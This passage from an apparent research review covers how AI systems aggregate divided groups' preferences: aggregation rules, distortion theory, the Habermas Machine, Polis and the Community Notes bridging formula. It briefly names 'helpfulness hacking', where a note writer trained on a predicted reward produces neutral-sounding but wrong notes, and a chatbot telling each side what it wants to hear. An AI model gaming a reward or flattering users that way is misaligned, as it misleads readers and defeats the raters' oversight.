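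Srewa and colleagues compared APPA with the mean and min rules on two sets of survey questions. GlobalOpinionQA covers people in different countries, and OpinionQA covers demographic groups in the United States. In one task, the model ranked the answer options from most to least popular. Each option in the right position earns credit, with more for the top positions, and a perfect match scores 1. Each cell shows the average score across groups, then the score for the worst-served group.

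| Data and model | Before training | Mean rule | Min rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.461 / 0.434 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.363 / 0.351 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.326 / 0.277 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| OpinionQA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.383 / 0.255 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
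| OpinionQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.364 / 0.231 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| OpinionQA, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.334 / 0.218 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

APPA served the worst-off group best in four of the six settings, and the min rule did so in the other two. The min rule beat the mean rule for the worst-off group in all six settings, and in three of them it also had the higher average, so the strict minimum didn't always leave the other groups worse off.

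The paper reports that APPA improves the worst-served group's score by up to 28% over the mean rule, which matches the rise from 0.359 to 0.461 in the first row. But the untrained model already scored 0.434, so most of that improvement only recovers what the mean rule had lost. APPA's gain over the untrained model is about 6%.

In the other task, the model predicted the percentage of people who would choose each option. APPA had the highest average and the highest worst-group score in five of six settings. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B on OpinionQA, where the min rule's average was 0.823 and APPA's was 0.780. Srewa and colleagues suggest that adaptive weights didn't help there because such a small model responded too weakly to the reward. Many of the differences in both tasks are only 0.01 to 0.03, and the tables have no error bars, so the exact order of the methods is uncertain.

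*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, published by the same researchers in December 2025, tested an earlier version of the adaptive rule on one model, Gemma-2B, and found weaker results. When they trained and tested on the ranking score, the adaptive rule had the best average, at 0.61 against 0.58 for the mean rule, but the mean rule scored better for the worst-served group, at 0.47 against 0.45. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, which contradicts its table. On the percentage task, with rewards based on the distance between predicted and target percentages, the mean, min and adaptive rules tied on both average and worst-group distance. The paper notes that opinions in this dataset may be fairly easy to reconcile.

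The models in both studies output only percentages or rankings, so neither study can show whether training for every group's approval makes written answers vague. If 90% of group L and 10% of group R choose an option, a prediction of 50% is equally far from both groups, so maximizing the worst-group score favors it.

### Can one policy serve every group?

In a separate line of theory, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much benefit people lose when training uses only their choices. It measures this by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average benefit to the trained policy's. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that people get half the benefit they could have had.

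Suppose each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and b measures how reliably their choices follow it. With one comparison per person, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee is

(b/2) × (e^b + 1) / (e^b − 1)

This is 1.08 at b = 1, where a person picks their best answer over their worst 73% of the time, and 2.07 at b = 4, where they do so 98% of the time. More reliable choices make the guarantee worse because they contain less information about how much people care.

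For example, suppose b = 4 and 17% of people get a benefit of 1 from one particular answer and nothing from any other. The remaining 83% get nothing from that answer and 0.1 from each of the others. Every comparison then splits 50 to 50, so the data can't identify the special answer, even though its average benefit is about twice that of any other.

Gölz and colleagues found that the best guarantee comes from Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy whose answers no other policy's would beat in a majority of comparisons. Ordinary RLHF did much worse, and its distortion could grow exponentially with b when training had to stay close to the reference policy. But *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to b if the compared answers come from the reference policy and developers cap extreme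 rewards before training the policy. That matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor.

These results concern the average person, not the worst-off group. If 80% of people benefit only from answer A and 20% only from B, a policy that always gives A has the best possible distortion, 1, but gives the other 20% no benefit.

Brodkey and colleagues extend the best guarantee to every group at once, including overlapping groups such as women and people under 40. They compare each group's benefit with what it would get from its own best fixed policy. Their algorithm keeps separate answer probabilities for each group and mixes those of all the groups a user belongs to. Each user's single comparison then updates the probabilities for all of that user's groups.

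In a test with ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with Nash learning applied to everyone together, and 1.12 with a coffee chosen at random. Nash learning therefore did worse on this measure than a random choice. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen invented people and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The figures were 1.07 for the new method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for a random choice.

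The method succeeds by giving different people different answers. If group L benefits only from answer A and group R only from answer B, a policy that is given each user's group can satisfy everyone. A policy that must treat all users alike can do no better than give each answer half the time, which leaves both groups with a distortion of 2. A chatbot that is given its users' politics could avoid this by telling each side what it wants to hear, but a text that both sides will read has to contain something both can accept.

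## Consensus statements written for divided groups

A *consensus statement* is a short text written to win the agreement of every member of a divided group. Researchers at DeepMind built two systems that write such statements and tested them on thousands of people in the UK. These tests are unusually direct, because the people whose approval the systems predicted also read and rated the statements.

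### Sixteen drafts and one choice

Bakker and colleagues used 2,922 questions about British policy, including whether to tax unhealthy foods and sugary drinks. A language model had generated them from 152 handwritten examples. The researchers removed questions that seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views, so the tests leave out some of the most bitter disputes. For each question, the system works as follows:

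1. Four or five people each write a short opinion, with a limit of five minutes.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla reads the question and all the opinions, and drafts 16 statements.
3. The reward model described earlier, which reads one person's opinion at a time, predicts how much each person would agree with each draft. For five people, that makes 80 scores.
4. An aggregation rule combines the scores for each draft. The main version of the system uses the mean rule.
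5. The group sees the draft with the highest combined score, and each member rates it from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality.

Bakker and colleagues used the combined score only to choose among finished drafts, not to train the statement-writing model by reinforcement learning. They trained the model to imitate earlier machine-written statements that participants had rated highly for quality. They ignored agreement ratings when selecting these examples so that the model would keep producing drafts with different positions. The combined score still influenced training indirectly, because it helped determine which statements participants saw in the second round of data collection, and some of those statements became training examples.

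Selection changes the output much less than reinforcement learning can. Picking one of 16 drafts makes any statement at most 16 times as likely. In the earlier 80/20 example, training with a weak KL penalty multiplied the odds of an answer by more than a million. A system that only selects is therefore less able to exploit errors in the reward model, but it will also miss a good compromise that the writer almost never drafts.

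### What participants preferred

In the main evaluation, groups preferred the selected statements more than 70% of the time over those from a prompted Chinchilla model without fine-tuning. In a smaller experiment with 224 people, the selected statements won 79.9% of comparisons with a model given three examples in its prompt (95% interval 73.9% to 85.6%) and 82.0% with a model given none (76.6% to 87.5%).

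Bakker and colleagues also compared the statements with opinions the participants had written themselves. Each person rated three machine-written statements and the opinions of the other three group members. People preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion 65% of the time (61% to 69%), or 59.5% (56% to 63%) on topics absent from the training data. This is a fairly easy test for the system, because the participants had written their opinions to express a view, not to win agreement.

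The results on divided groups matter more here. Before reading any statements, participants rated a plain position such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads." In about half the rounds, at least one member took the opposite side from the rest. The next table covers only these rounds, with 95% intervals in brackets. A statement counts as less divisive if a larger share of the group agreed with it than had been on the same side at the start.

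| System | Statements less divisive than the original position | Rounds with unanimous support |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned writer, best of 16 drafts | 65.6% (61.9–69.3) | 40.8% (35.4–46.2) |
| Fine-tuned writer, no selection | 58.8% (54.9–62.6) | 31.9% (26.8–36.9) |
| Prompted model with examples | 53.1% (49.4–57.2) | 31.6% (26.4–36.6) |
| Prompted model without examples | 54.6% (50.8–58.4) | 33.8% (28.7–39.2) |

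Selecting statements by predicted individual approval raised the rate of unanimous support by about nine percentage points, while fine-tuning alone did not raise it. Fine-tuning did raise the odds of a higher agreement rating, by about 49%, and selection raised them by a further 13%. So fine-tuning mostly led to statements that people liked better, and selection helped win over the last dissenters.

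The standard for unanimity was low. Members only had to "somewhat agree", each system had two chances per round, and the paper's formula excludes neutral ratings. Even a prompted model from 2022 met this standard in a third of divided rounds.

The published examples take fairly definite positions. In one, two of three participants thought speed limits were mostly fine, and the third wanted lower limits to cut pollution and deaths. The selected statement adopts the majority's position that current limits are appropriate, but accommodates the dissenter by calling for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about fuel use and pollution.

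A weaker example, on subsidising house prices, consists of one new sentence in favour of subsidies followed by one participant's entire opinion, copied word for word. It leaves out the view of a participant who opposed any subsidy. Bakker and colleagues chose both examples at random from the divisive questions, but two examples are too few to show how often the system copied opinions.

### The aggregation rule made no measurable difference

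When people rated the statements that the mean, product and min rules selected, no rule reliably scored highest on the measure it was meant to maximize. The three pairs of rules were compared on three measures, and eight of the nine differences were within the range of chance. In the ninth comparison, the mean rule scored higher than the min rule on minimum agreement, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

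The reversed result could be due to chance. Nine independent comparisons with 95% intervals would produce at least one false positive 37% of the time, although these nine comparisons overlap and so aren't independent. The other eight results are harder to dismiss. Most of the differences between rules in earlier sections came from invented scores, simulated users or survey data. When people with real disagreements rated the statements, the choice of rule had no reliable effect on the least satisfied member.

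One of Bakker and colleagues' examples fits their explanation that the mean rule already raises the lowest ratings. In it, four people considered whether to ban smoking in the home, and only one clearly wanted a ban.

| Statement | Ratings by the four participants | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban it in public places but not at home (best of 16 drafts) | 5, 7, 3, 7 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Ban it at home if children are present (fine-tuned writer, no selection) | 4, 6, 2, 4 | 4.0 | 2 |
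| Ban it at home (prompted model with examples) | 2, 3, 6, 3 | 3.5 | 2 |

The mean and min rules would both choose the first of these three statements, because it has the highest mean and the highest minimum. The person who wanted a full ban rated the partial ban even lower than the statement that rejected a ban at home, although the partial ban looks like the natural compromise.

Errors in the reward model are a second possible explanation, and they could also account for the reversed result. Suppose five people would agree equally with a draft, and the model's errors for them are independent and normally distributed. Error alone then makes the lowest of the five predicted scores vary about 1.5 times as much as their average. If the members' true agreement tends to rise and fall together, choosing the draft with the highest average predicted score can be a better way to find the one with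 the highest true minimum than choosing by the predicted minimum.

The test may also have left little room for the rules to produce different results. All 16 drafts came from one model prompted to write a consensus, and in half the groups in the main evaluation, no one held the opposing view. Bakker and colleagues add that their participants may have been fairly similar to one another, which would raise agreement with every statement. As noted earlier, the reward model's scores may not be comparable between people, so the lowest score, which the min rule relies on, could have belonged to someone other than the least satisfied person.

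*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), a later project with similar findings, describes a public website where AI agents write and rank consensus statements for their users. When the researchers counted the same rankings by two methods, the winning statements scored almost the same. Changing the instructions given to a model that wrote a single statement made a much larger difference.

These results cover selection from a small set of drafts. Reinforcement learning with the min rule would optimize the writer much more strongly for text that the least satisfied person's reward model scores highly, so the rules could still produce different text under that kind of training. But a developer who plans to choose among a dozen or so drafts would probably gain more from a better writer or reward model than from a different rule.

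### Leaving someone's opinion out

A system could earn good ratings by writing sensible, generic text about each topic without using the group's opinions. To check for this, Bakker and colleagues generated some statements with one or two of the five members' opinions left out, without telling the group. All five members still rated these statements.

People whose opinions the system had used rated their agreement with the statement 0.47 points higher on the seven-point scale than people whose opinions it had left out (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated its quality only 0.10 points higher, and the interval of −0.05 to 0.25 includes zero. The gap in agreement was significantly larger than the gap in quality (p = 0.0036). So the people left out noticed, to some degree, that the statement fitted their views less well, rather than simply thinking it was badly written.

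Both gaps would be zero if the system wrote the same agreeable paragraph for every group, so the test rules out this simplest version of the worry. Leaving a view out also lowered approval somewhat, so selecting statements by predicted approval should favor including it.

The test doesn't rule out vague answers, because a text can be both tailored and vague. If one resident is worried about household budgets and another about children's teeth, a statement could mention both concerns and recommend nothing, and each resident would probably rate it higher for the mention. Copying residents' sentences would have a similar effect, since people presumably agree with what they wrote. The half-point gap is also modest, which suggests that much of the agreement didn't depend on whether the system had read people's opinions.

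### The Habermas Machine's simulated election

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., *Science*, 2024) expanded this approach into a fuller process. Its system, the Habermas Machine, is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

The new system also drafts 16 statements with a fine-tuned Chinchilla model and predicts each person's reaction with a reward model. But it uses the predicted scores only to work out how each person would rank the drafts, and then holds a simulated election. It no longer adds or compares scores across people. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give two reasons for the change: scores may not be comparable between people, and combining them may reward exaggeration.

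The election uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other by a majority wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method ranks the drafts by chains of wins, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote, which is useful when one model has written all 16.

Ranking avoids the need to compare scores across groups, but it gives up the requirement that every group approve. Suppose three supporters and two opponents of the drinks tax rank the four answers from the earlier example according to their groups' scores. The supporters prefer A (for the tax), then D (two-sided), C (vague) and B (against). The opponents prefer B, then C, D and A. Answer A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the majority's partisan answer wins the election.

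Now suppose one supporter is a moderate who prefers D to A. The two opponents also prefer D to A, so D beats A by three votes to two. D beats B and C by the same margin, so the group gets the two-sided answer. A minority can therefore influence the result only when the majority is divided. The min rule would have picked the vague answer in both cases.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine with parts removed and report that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. Those tests compared using an election with not using one, so they don't show that this voting method works better than the mean or min rule would have.

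### Comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues tested whether people could write consensus statements as well as the machine. They recruited 75 groups of six and made one randomly chosen member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever their group preferred their statement. The other members then compared one statement from the mediator with one from the machine.

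Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The estimate was 57.5% (95% interval 53.5% to 61.4%) in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and questions. The machine's statements also received higher ratings for endorsement and quality. They were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

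Raters from outside the groups found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly. This pattern is consistent with an election that a united majority can win without the minority's votes.

The machine's advantage over the human mediators is real but small, and those mediators were ordinary participants, so professionals might have done better than the machine. Tessler and colleagues emphasize speed more than this advantage, since the machine took seconds and the people took several minutes.

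### Critiques and the minority's share

The human mediators wrote only one statement per question. The Habermas Machine normally has a second round. After members rank several initial statements, they privately write critiques of the winner. The system then drafts new statements from the opinions, the winner and the critiques, and the members vote again.

In three sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they had put more work into it. In another experiment, 245 people wrote critiques, but the system used them for only some of the revised statements. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques above those that didn't, so the content of the critiques made a difference.

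To measure whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues converted each opinion and statement into a list of numbers and placed it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

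The likely reason is that the initial statement suits the majority, so the minority has more to object to and its critiques move the revision toward its own views. On a scale where the majority's opinions are at +1 and the minority's are at −1, those weights put the initial statement at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28. The shift is modest, and the revised statement is still closer to the majority's opinions.

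A statement may fall near the middle because it includes the minority's reasons, or because it contains little that would place it on either side. The measure is also imprecise, because where an opinion falls on the line accounts for only 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed with the original position. So the rise from 0.29 to 0.36 shows that critiques moved the text, but not that the text represented the minority better.

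In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) found that more ambiguous Habermas Machine statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings than clearer ones, and about as much disagreement. This is some evidence that ambiguity did not help the statements win agreement, but the finding is only a correlation, and simulated raters judged how ambiguous each statement was.

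*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, a 2026 experiment with 96 people in South Korea, put one junior member in each group with three seniors. In one condition, an AI system rewrote the junior member's private messages and posted them to the group. The juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied, partly because the seniors discounted messages that seemed to come from a machine. The Habermas Machine differs in that everyone's views go through it and no one knows whose critique changed the text. But its minority weights don't measure whether dissenters felt that the others had listened.

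### How far people's views moved

Participants rated their position on each question before and after the session. Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the minority's share of the group from the majority's. A three-to-two split gives 20 percentage points, and a four-to-one split gives 60.

This measure rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main sets of groups. One person changing sides in a group of five usually moves it by 40 points, so the average rise is roughly equal to one person switching in every fifth group. In the first set, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

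When asked directly, people said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%. Yet in two thirds of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. Many apparently saw the statement as compatible with what they already thought.

Division did not change in a comparison set of 372 people who rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. These people also wrote no critiques, so the extra reflection from writing critiques might partly explain why division fell among people who rated group statements. But groups with human mediators wrote no critiques either, and their views converged to a similar degree in the rounds where the mediator's statement won. This suggests that the convergence comes from a good shared statement, whoever writes it, although the analysis was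 exploratory.

Reflection can still affect other outcomes, such as the quality of discussion. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned some of 391 small groups to talk through their views with a chatbot before meeting. Their later discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a standard quality index than those of groups with no preparation, and 0.27 higher than those of groups whose members had reflected alone. The chatbot did not write a statement for the groups, so members had to find any agreement themselves.

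In the Habermas Machine sessions, opinion moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The larger side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the smaller side in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards the majority because they had read more statements that leaned that way, and found no relationship. The content of the statements may have persuaded people, or people in the minority may have given way after learning that they were outnumbered.

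For a more realistic test, the researchers ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The assembly met for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Opinions moved in a consistent direction on five of them.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
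| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two and marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change. A 12-percentage-point shift in opinion on asylum calls for a check for political bias, and Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the political lean of the statements and the direction in which groups moved. But every group in the assembly used the Habermas Machine, so without a comparison group that discussed the same questions in another way, we can't tell how much of the change the system caused.

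### Larger groups and public use

The published tests of the Habermas Machine used groups of up to five. Current language models can read thousands of opinions at once, but Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that maximising endorsement in a large group might produce short, bland statements. They propose working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, then combine these statements in two further stages. People could inspect the text at every stage.

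Using layers could also eliminate a minority's view. If three people at every table of ten oppose the drinks tax, and each table elects the text its majority prefers, the opponents' view might not reach the second stage, although 300 of the thousand people hold it. Seating like-minded people together would avoid this, but each table would then have less disagreement to resolve.

Low and colleagues tried to include more people by having an AI agent take part in deliberations for each user of a site called Habermolt. The agent interviews its user, writes opinions and candidate statements, and ranks the candidates. The site combines the rankings using the Schulze voting method. By May 2026, it had hosted 140 deliberations and collected 2,404 opinions.

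The researchers compared this process with other ways of writing a statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, estimated how often each user would find a method's statement more representative than one written by a simply prompted model. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how much practical detail the method's statement gave policymakers. Each cell lists the OpenAI judge's figure first.

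| Method | Preferred as more representative | Practical detail |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 50% / 50% (baseline) | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Prompt asking for specifics | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents' statements, Schulze method | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Agents' statements, Bradley-Terry scores | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both highly representative and highly specific, because naming who should act and by when will lose some people's support. The OpenAI judge's figures support this, but the Anthropic judge rated the specific statements nearly as representative as the agents' own, so the trade-off may depend heavily on the judge. No human users rated the statements in this comparison.

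The agents may be the weaker part of the system. Opinions they wrote without a new interview resembled one another more than opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 whose agents ran on the site had revised an opinion. Agreement among such agents may partly reflect the tendencies of the language model that wrote their opinions.

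*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) objects to machine-written consensus in general and argues that AI should find agreement among statements people write themselves.

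## Bridging: rewarding approval from people who usually disagree

In the Habermas Machine's election, a united majority can win without any support from the minority. *Bridging* makes that harder because it gives little credit for approval that a person's usual alignment already predicts. An argument for the drinks tax gains little if the tax's supporters like it, but a lot if opponents like it too. The min rule, by contrast, does not depend on whether anyone's reaction was predictable.

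### Agreement across opinion clusters

Polis is an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements. It sorts people who vote alike into clusters and gives each statement a score called *group-aware consensus*:

consensus = P(agree | cluster 1) × P(agree | cluster 2) × …

Each factor is the estimated chance that a random member of that cluster agrees. This applies the product rule to agreement rates in groups identified from the votes, so a cluster's size has no effect. Suppose one cluster is twice as large as the other. A statement with 95% agreement in the large cluster and 40% in the small one has 77% agreement overall but a consensus of 0.38. A statement with 75% agreement in both has slightly less overall support but a consensus of 0.56.

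In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used this score to choose principles for training a language model. They asked 1,002 US adults how an AI chatbot should behave, and collected 38,252 votes on the participants' own suggestions. Polis sorted the participants into two clusters. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The researchers added statements from the highest score down until they had as many distinct ideas as the AI company Anthropic's existing list of principles. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement could reach this with just over 85% agreement in both clusters, or with about 72% in one if everyone in the other agreed. The two-sided answer about the drinks tax, at 0.315, would be well below the cut-off.

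A fixed cut-off becomes stricter as the number of clusters grows. Agreement of 90% in every cluster gives a score of 0.81 with two clusters but 0.59 with five.

The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and mathematics tests. But participants had voted on principles, not on answers. People on both sides may agree that a chatbot should be balanced but disagree about whether a particular answer is balanced.

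### The Community Notes formula

Community Notes is a feature of the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the feature's original name, published the formula behind the decision to show a note to everyone:

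predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

- μ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- i(u) is the generosity of rater u.
- f(u) and f(n) are the positions of the rater and the note on a viewpoint axis. Their product is positive when both are on the same side.
- i(n), the note term, is the approval that the other terms leave unexplained. This is the bridging score.

The system estimates every term from the ratings alone, without being given any labels for which side a rater is on. It does this by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times heavier on the note term, i(n), than on the viewpoint factors, so when either could explain some approval, the model attributes most of it to viewpoint. X shows a note if i(n) is at least 0.40, the note's viewpoint factor, f(n), is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further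 checks.

The next table shows worked examples for four invented notes with 20 ratings each. Raters in group L have a viewpoint of +1, those in group R have −1, and μ + i(u) is 0.2 for every rater. The penalty on the note term acts like nine extra ratings that pull the term towards zero. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives a penalty of about this size for the current system.

| Ratings | Average rating | Note term i(n) | Note's viewpoint f(n) |
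|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from L, all helpful | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 18 from L and 2 from R, all helpful | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 10 from L, all helpful; 10 from R, none helpful | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 10 from each side, 8 of them helpful | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

Only the last note reaches 0.40. A note approved unanimously by raters from L alone scores 0.12, because the formula attributes five times as much of that approval to the raters' viewpoint as to the note itself. Replacing two of those raters with two from R who also approve triples the score. The note that splits the sides completely still scores 0.21, because its average rating is above the 0.2 that these raters give by default.

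Laprevotte points out that approval from the expected side can count against a note. If a note has i(n) = 0.45 and f(n) = 0.40, the predicted rating from someone with a viewpoint of +1 is 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.40 = 1.05. The highest possible rating is 1, so even a "helpful" rating falls short of the prediction and slightly lowers the note term.

### A discount, not a veto

The table applies the formula to the four drinks-tax answers to show what bridging changes. It uses each group's acceptance rate as its average rating and compares an audience of 16 supporters and 4 opponents with an evenly split one.

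| Answer | Average rating, 16 L and 4 R | Note term, 16 L and 4 R | Note term, 10 L and 10 R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for the tax | **0.78** | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| B: argues against it | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| C: vague | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| D: two-sided | 0.65 | **0.23** | **0.26** |

With the 80/20 audience, the majority's argument, A, scores highest on a plain average, but the two-sided answer, D, scores highest on the note term. Bridging therefore removes most of the majority's advantage without anyone labeling the groups. None of the four answers would reach 0.40, however many people rated them.

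Still, a gain on one side can make up for a loss on the other. With equal numbers from each side, the viewpoint terms cancel and the note term ranks answers as the mean rule does. A note that all of L and 60% of R find helpful scores 0.41, the same as one that 80% of each side find helpful. The min rule would rank the second note higher. This formula therefore gives no guarantee for the least satisfied group.

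Wojcik and colleagues tested the formula against a simple rule that required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". In a survey of Twitter users, Republicans found the formula's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the comparison notes, and Democrats about three points. People who saw the formula's notes were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for the simple rule. The researchers had used that survey to choose among formulas, which tends to overstate how well the chosen one works. In a later survey, which also included lower-scoring notes, the reduction was 26%.

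### Disagreements that don't fit on one axis

The original model used a single viewpoint axis because a second one barely improved its predictions on the small early dataset. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) repeated the test on far more data. One axis cut the typical prediction error from 0.377 to 0.309, a second cut it to 0.290, and a third made almost no difference.

They interpret the main axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. To check that the second axis didn't just reflect certain topics, they estimated raters' positions without using any notes on COVID or Ukraine, then predicted the same raters' ratings of notes on those topics. Including positions on the second axis improved the predictions considerably. This supports the existence of a second kind of disagreement, but doesn't establish that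 it is about institutional trust.

A note can therefore win approval from both left and right while dividing people who trust official sources from people who don't. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that were neutral on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral.

Adding an axis wouldn't by itself get those notes published, because their note terms are low in the two-axis model too. Someone would still have to decide which divisions a note must bridge. Requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than the current rule, while accepting agreement across either would be looser. The developer choosing between party and age in the divided town faces the same problem, except that here the choice is implicit in the number of axes.

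### Why most notes never appear

X publishes only about one note in ten, and the share is lower on subjects that divide the two sides. Andreou and Sirivianos found that it published 27.2% of notes about scams, but 7.4% of those about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza.

Notes can stay unpublished because they have too few ratings, as well as because raters disagree. Because of the penalty, a note with ten ratings needs them to average about 0.76 above what the rater and viewpoint terms predict, while a note with 100 ratings needs only 0.44. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed every other main check and found that a third would clear the threshold if they received more ratings like the ones they had. Of the older notes in that third, 44% received no further ratings that counted after the first day.

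Wojcik and colleagues set the heavy penalty because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one. Laprevotte proposes to loosen the system but keep its standard by publishing a note once its support on both sides is at least as strong as that of several notes X has already published. On past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes, which a separate sample of raters judged about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule published.

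### Selecting text by predicted ratings

The formula needs ratings from people, so it can't score a text that nobody has read. De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, solved this by predicting the ratings. Their system combines the notes people have proposed for a post into a better one:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes 100 candidates from different selections of the existing notes.
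2. A neural network predicts how each member of a random jury of past raters would rate each candidate. Its inputs are the post, the candidate and two numbers for the rater, i(u) and f(u).
3. The system draws a rating for each juror according to the predicted probabilities. Always taking the likeliest rating would produce too many "helpful" ones.
4. It keeps the jurors' terms fixed and calculates the note term that best fits their ratings.
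5. It discards candidates that are argumentative, speculative or too long, or that add new links, and picks the one with the highest note term.

The network works like a set of group-specific reward models, but it uses a position on an axis instead of a group label. After training on 2.1 million ratings, it identified the most helpful of a post's existing notes 70% of the time, almost twice as often as guessing would.

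In a test with 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, participants preferred the selected text to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. In another test, 20 people preferred it to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from having a language model combine the notes, and selection added to it.

The note terms calculated from participants' ratings averaged 0.32, clearly above the 0.24 for the existing notes but below the network's predictions, which were above 0.40 for every post the researchers included. Choosing the highest of 100 predictions favours candidates that the network overrates, which may explain part of the shortfall. Each text also had only about five ratings, so the penalty would have lowered its score.

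Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose moving from selecting notes to training the model that writes them. In what they call reinforcement learning from community feedback, a reward model would predict how many kinds of people would rate a note, and the note term computed from those predicted ratings would be the policy's reward. They report no training results. They expect that a policy trained on this reward alone would settle on bland notes, so they suggest rewarding novelty as well.

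Training would also exploit the predictor's mistakes more than selection does. One result is notes that sound neutral and well supported but are wrong, which Li, De and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking". The network in *Supernotes* would be vulnerable to this because its only input is the text, so it can't check whether a linked source supports the claim.

### Results since AI writers joined

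X began accepting notes written by AI systems in September 2025, with people still doing all the rating. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these systems, the Community Writer. One of its two writing models is a version of the language model Grok, trained further on data about which notes people had found helpful. Another customised Grok model predicts whether a draft will reach helpful status and rejects the weak ones. A third component monitors early ratings, sorted by the raters' viewpoint, and deletes notes that seem likely to fail.

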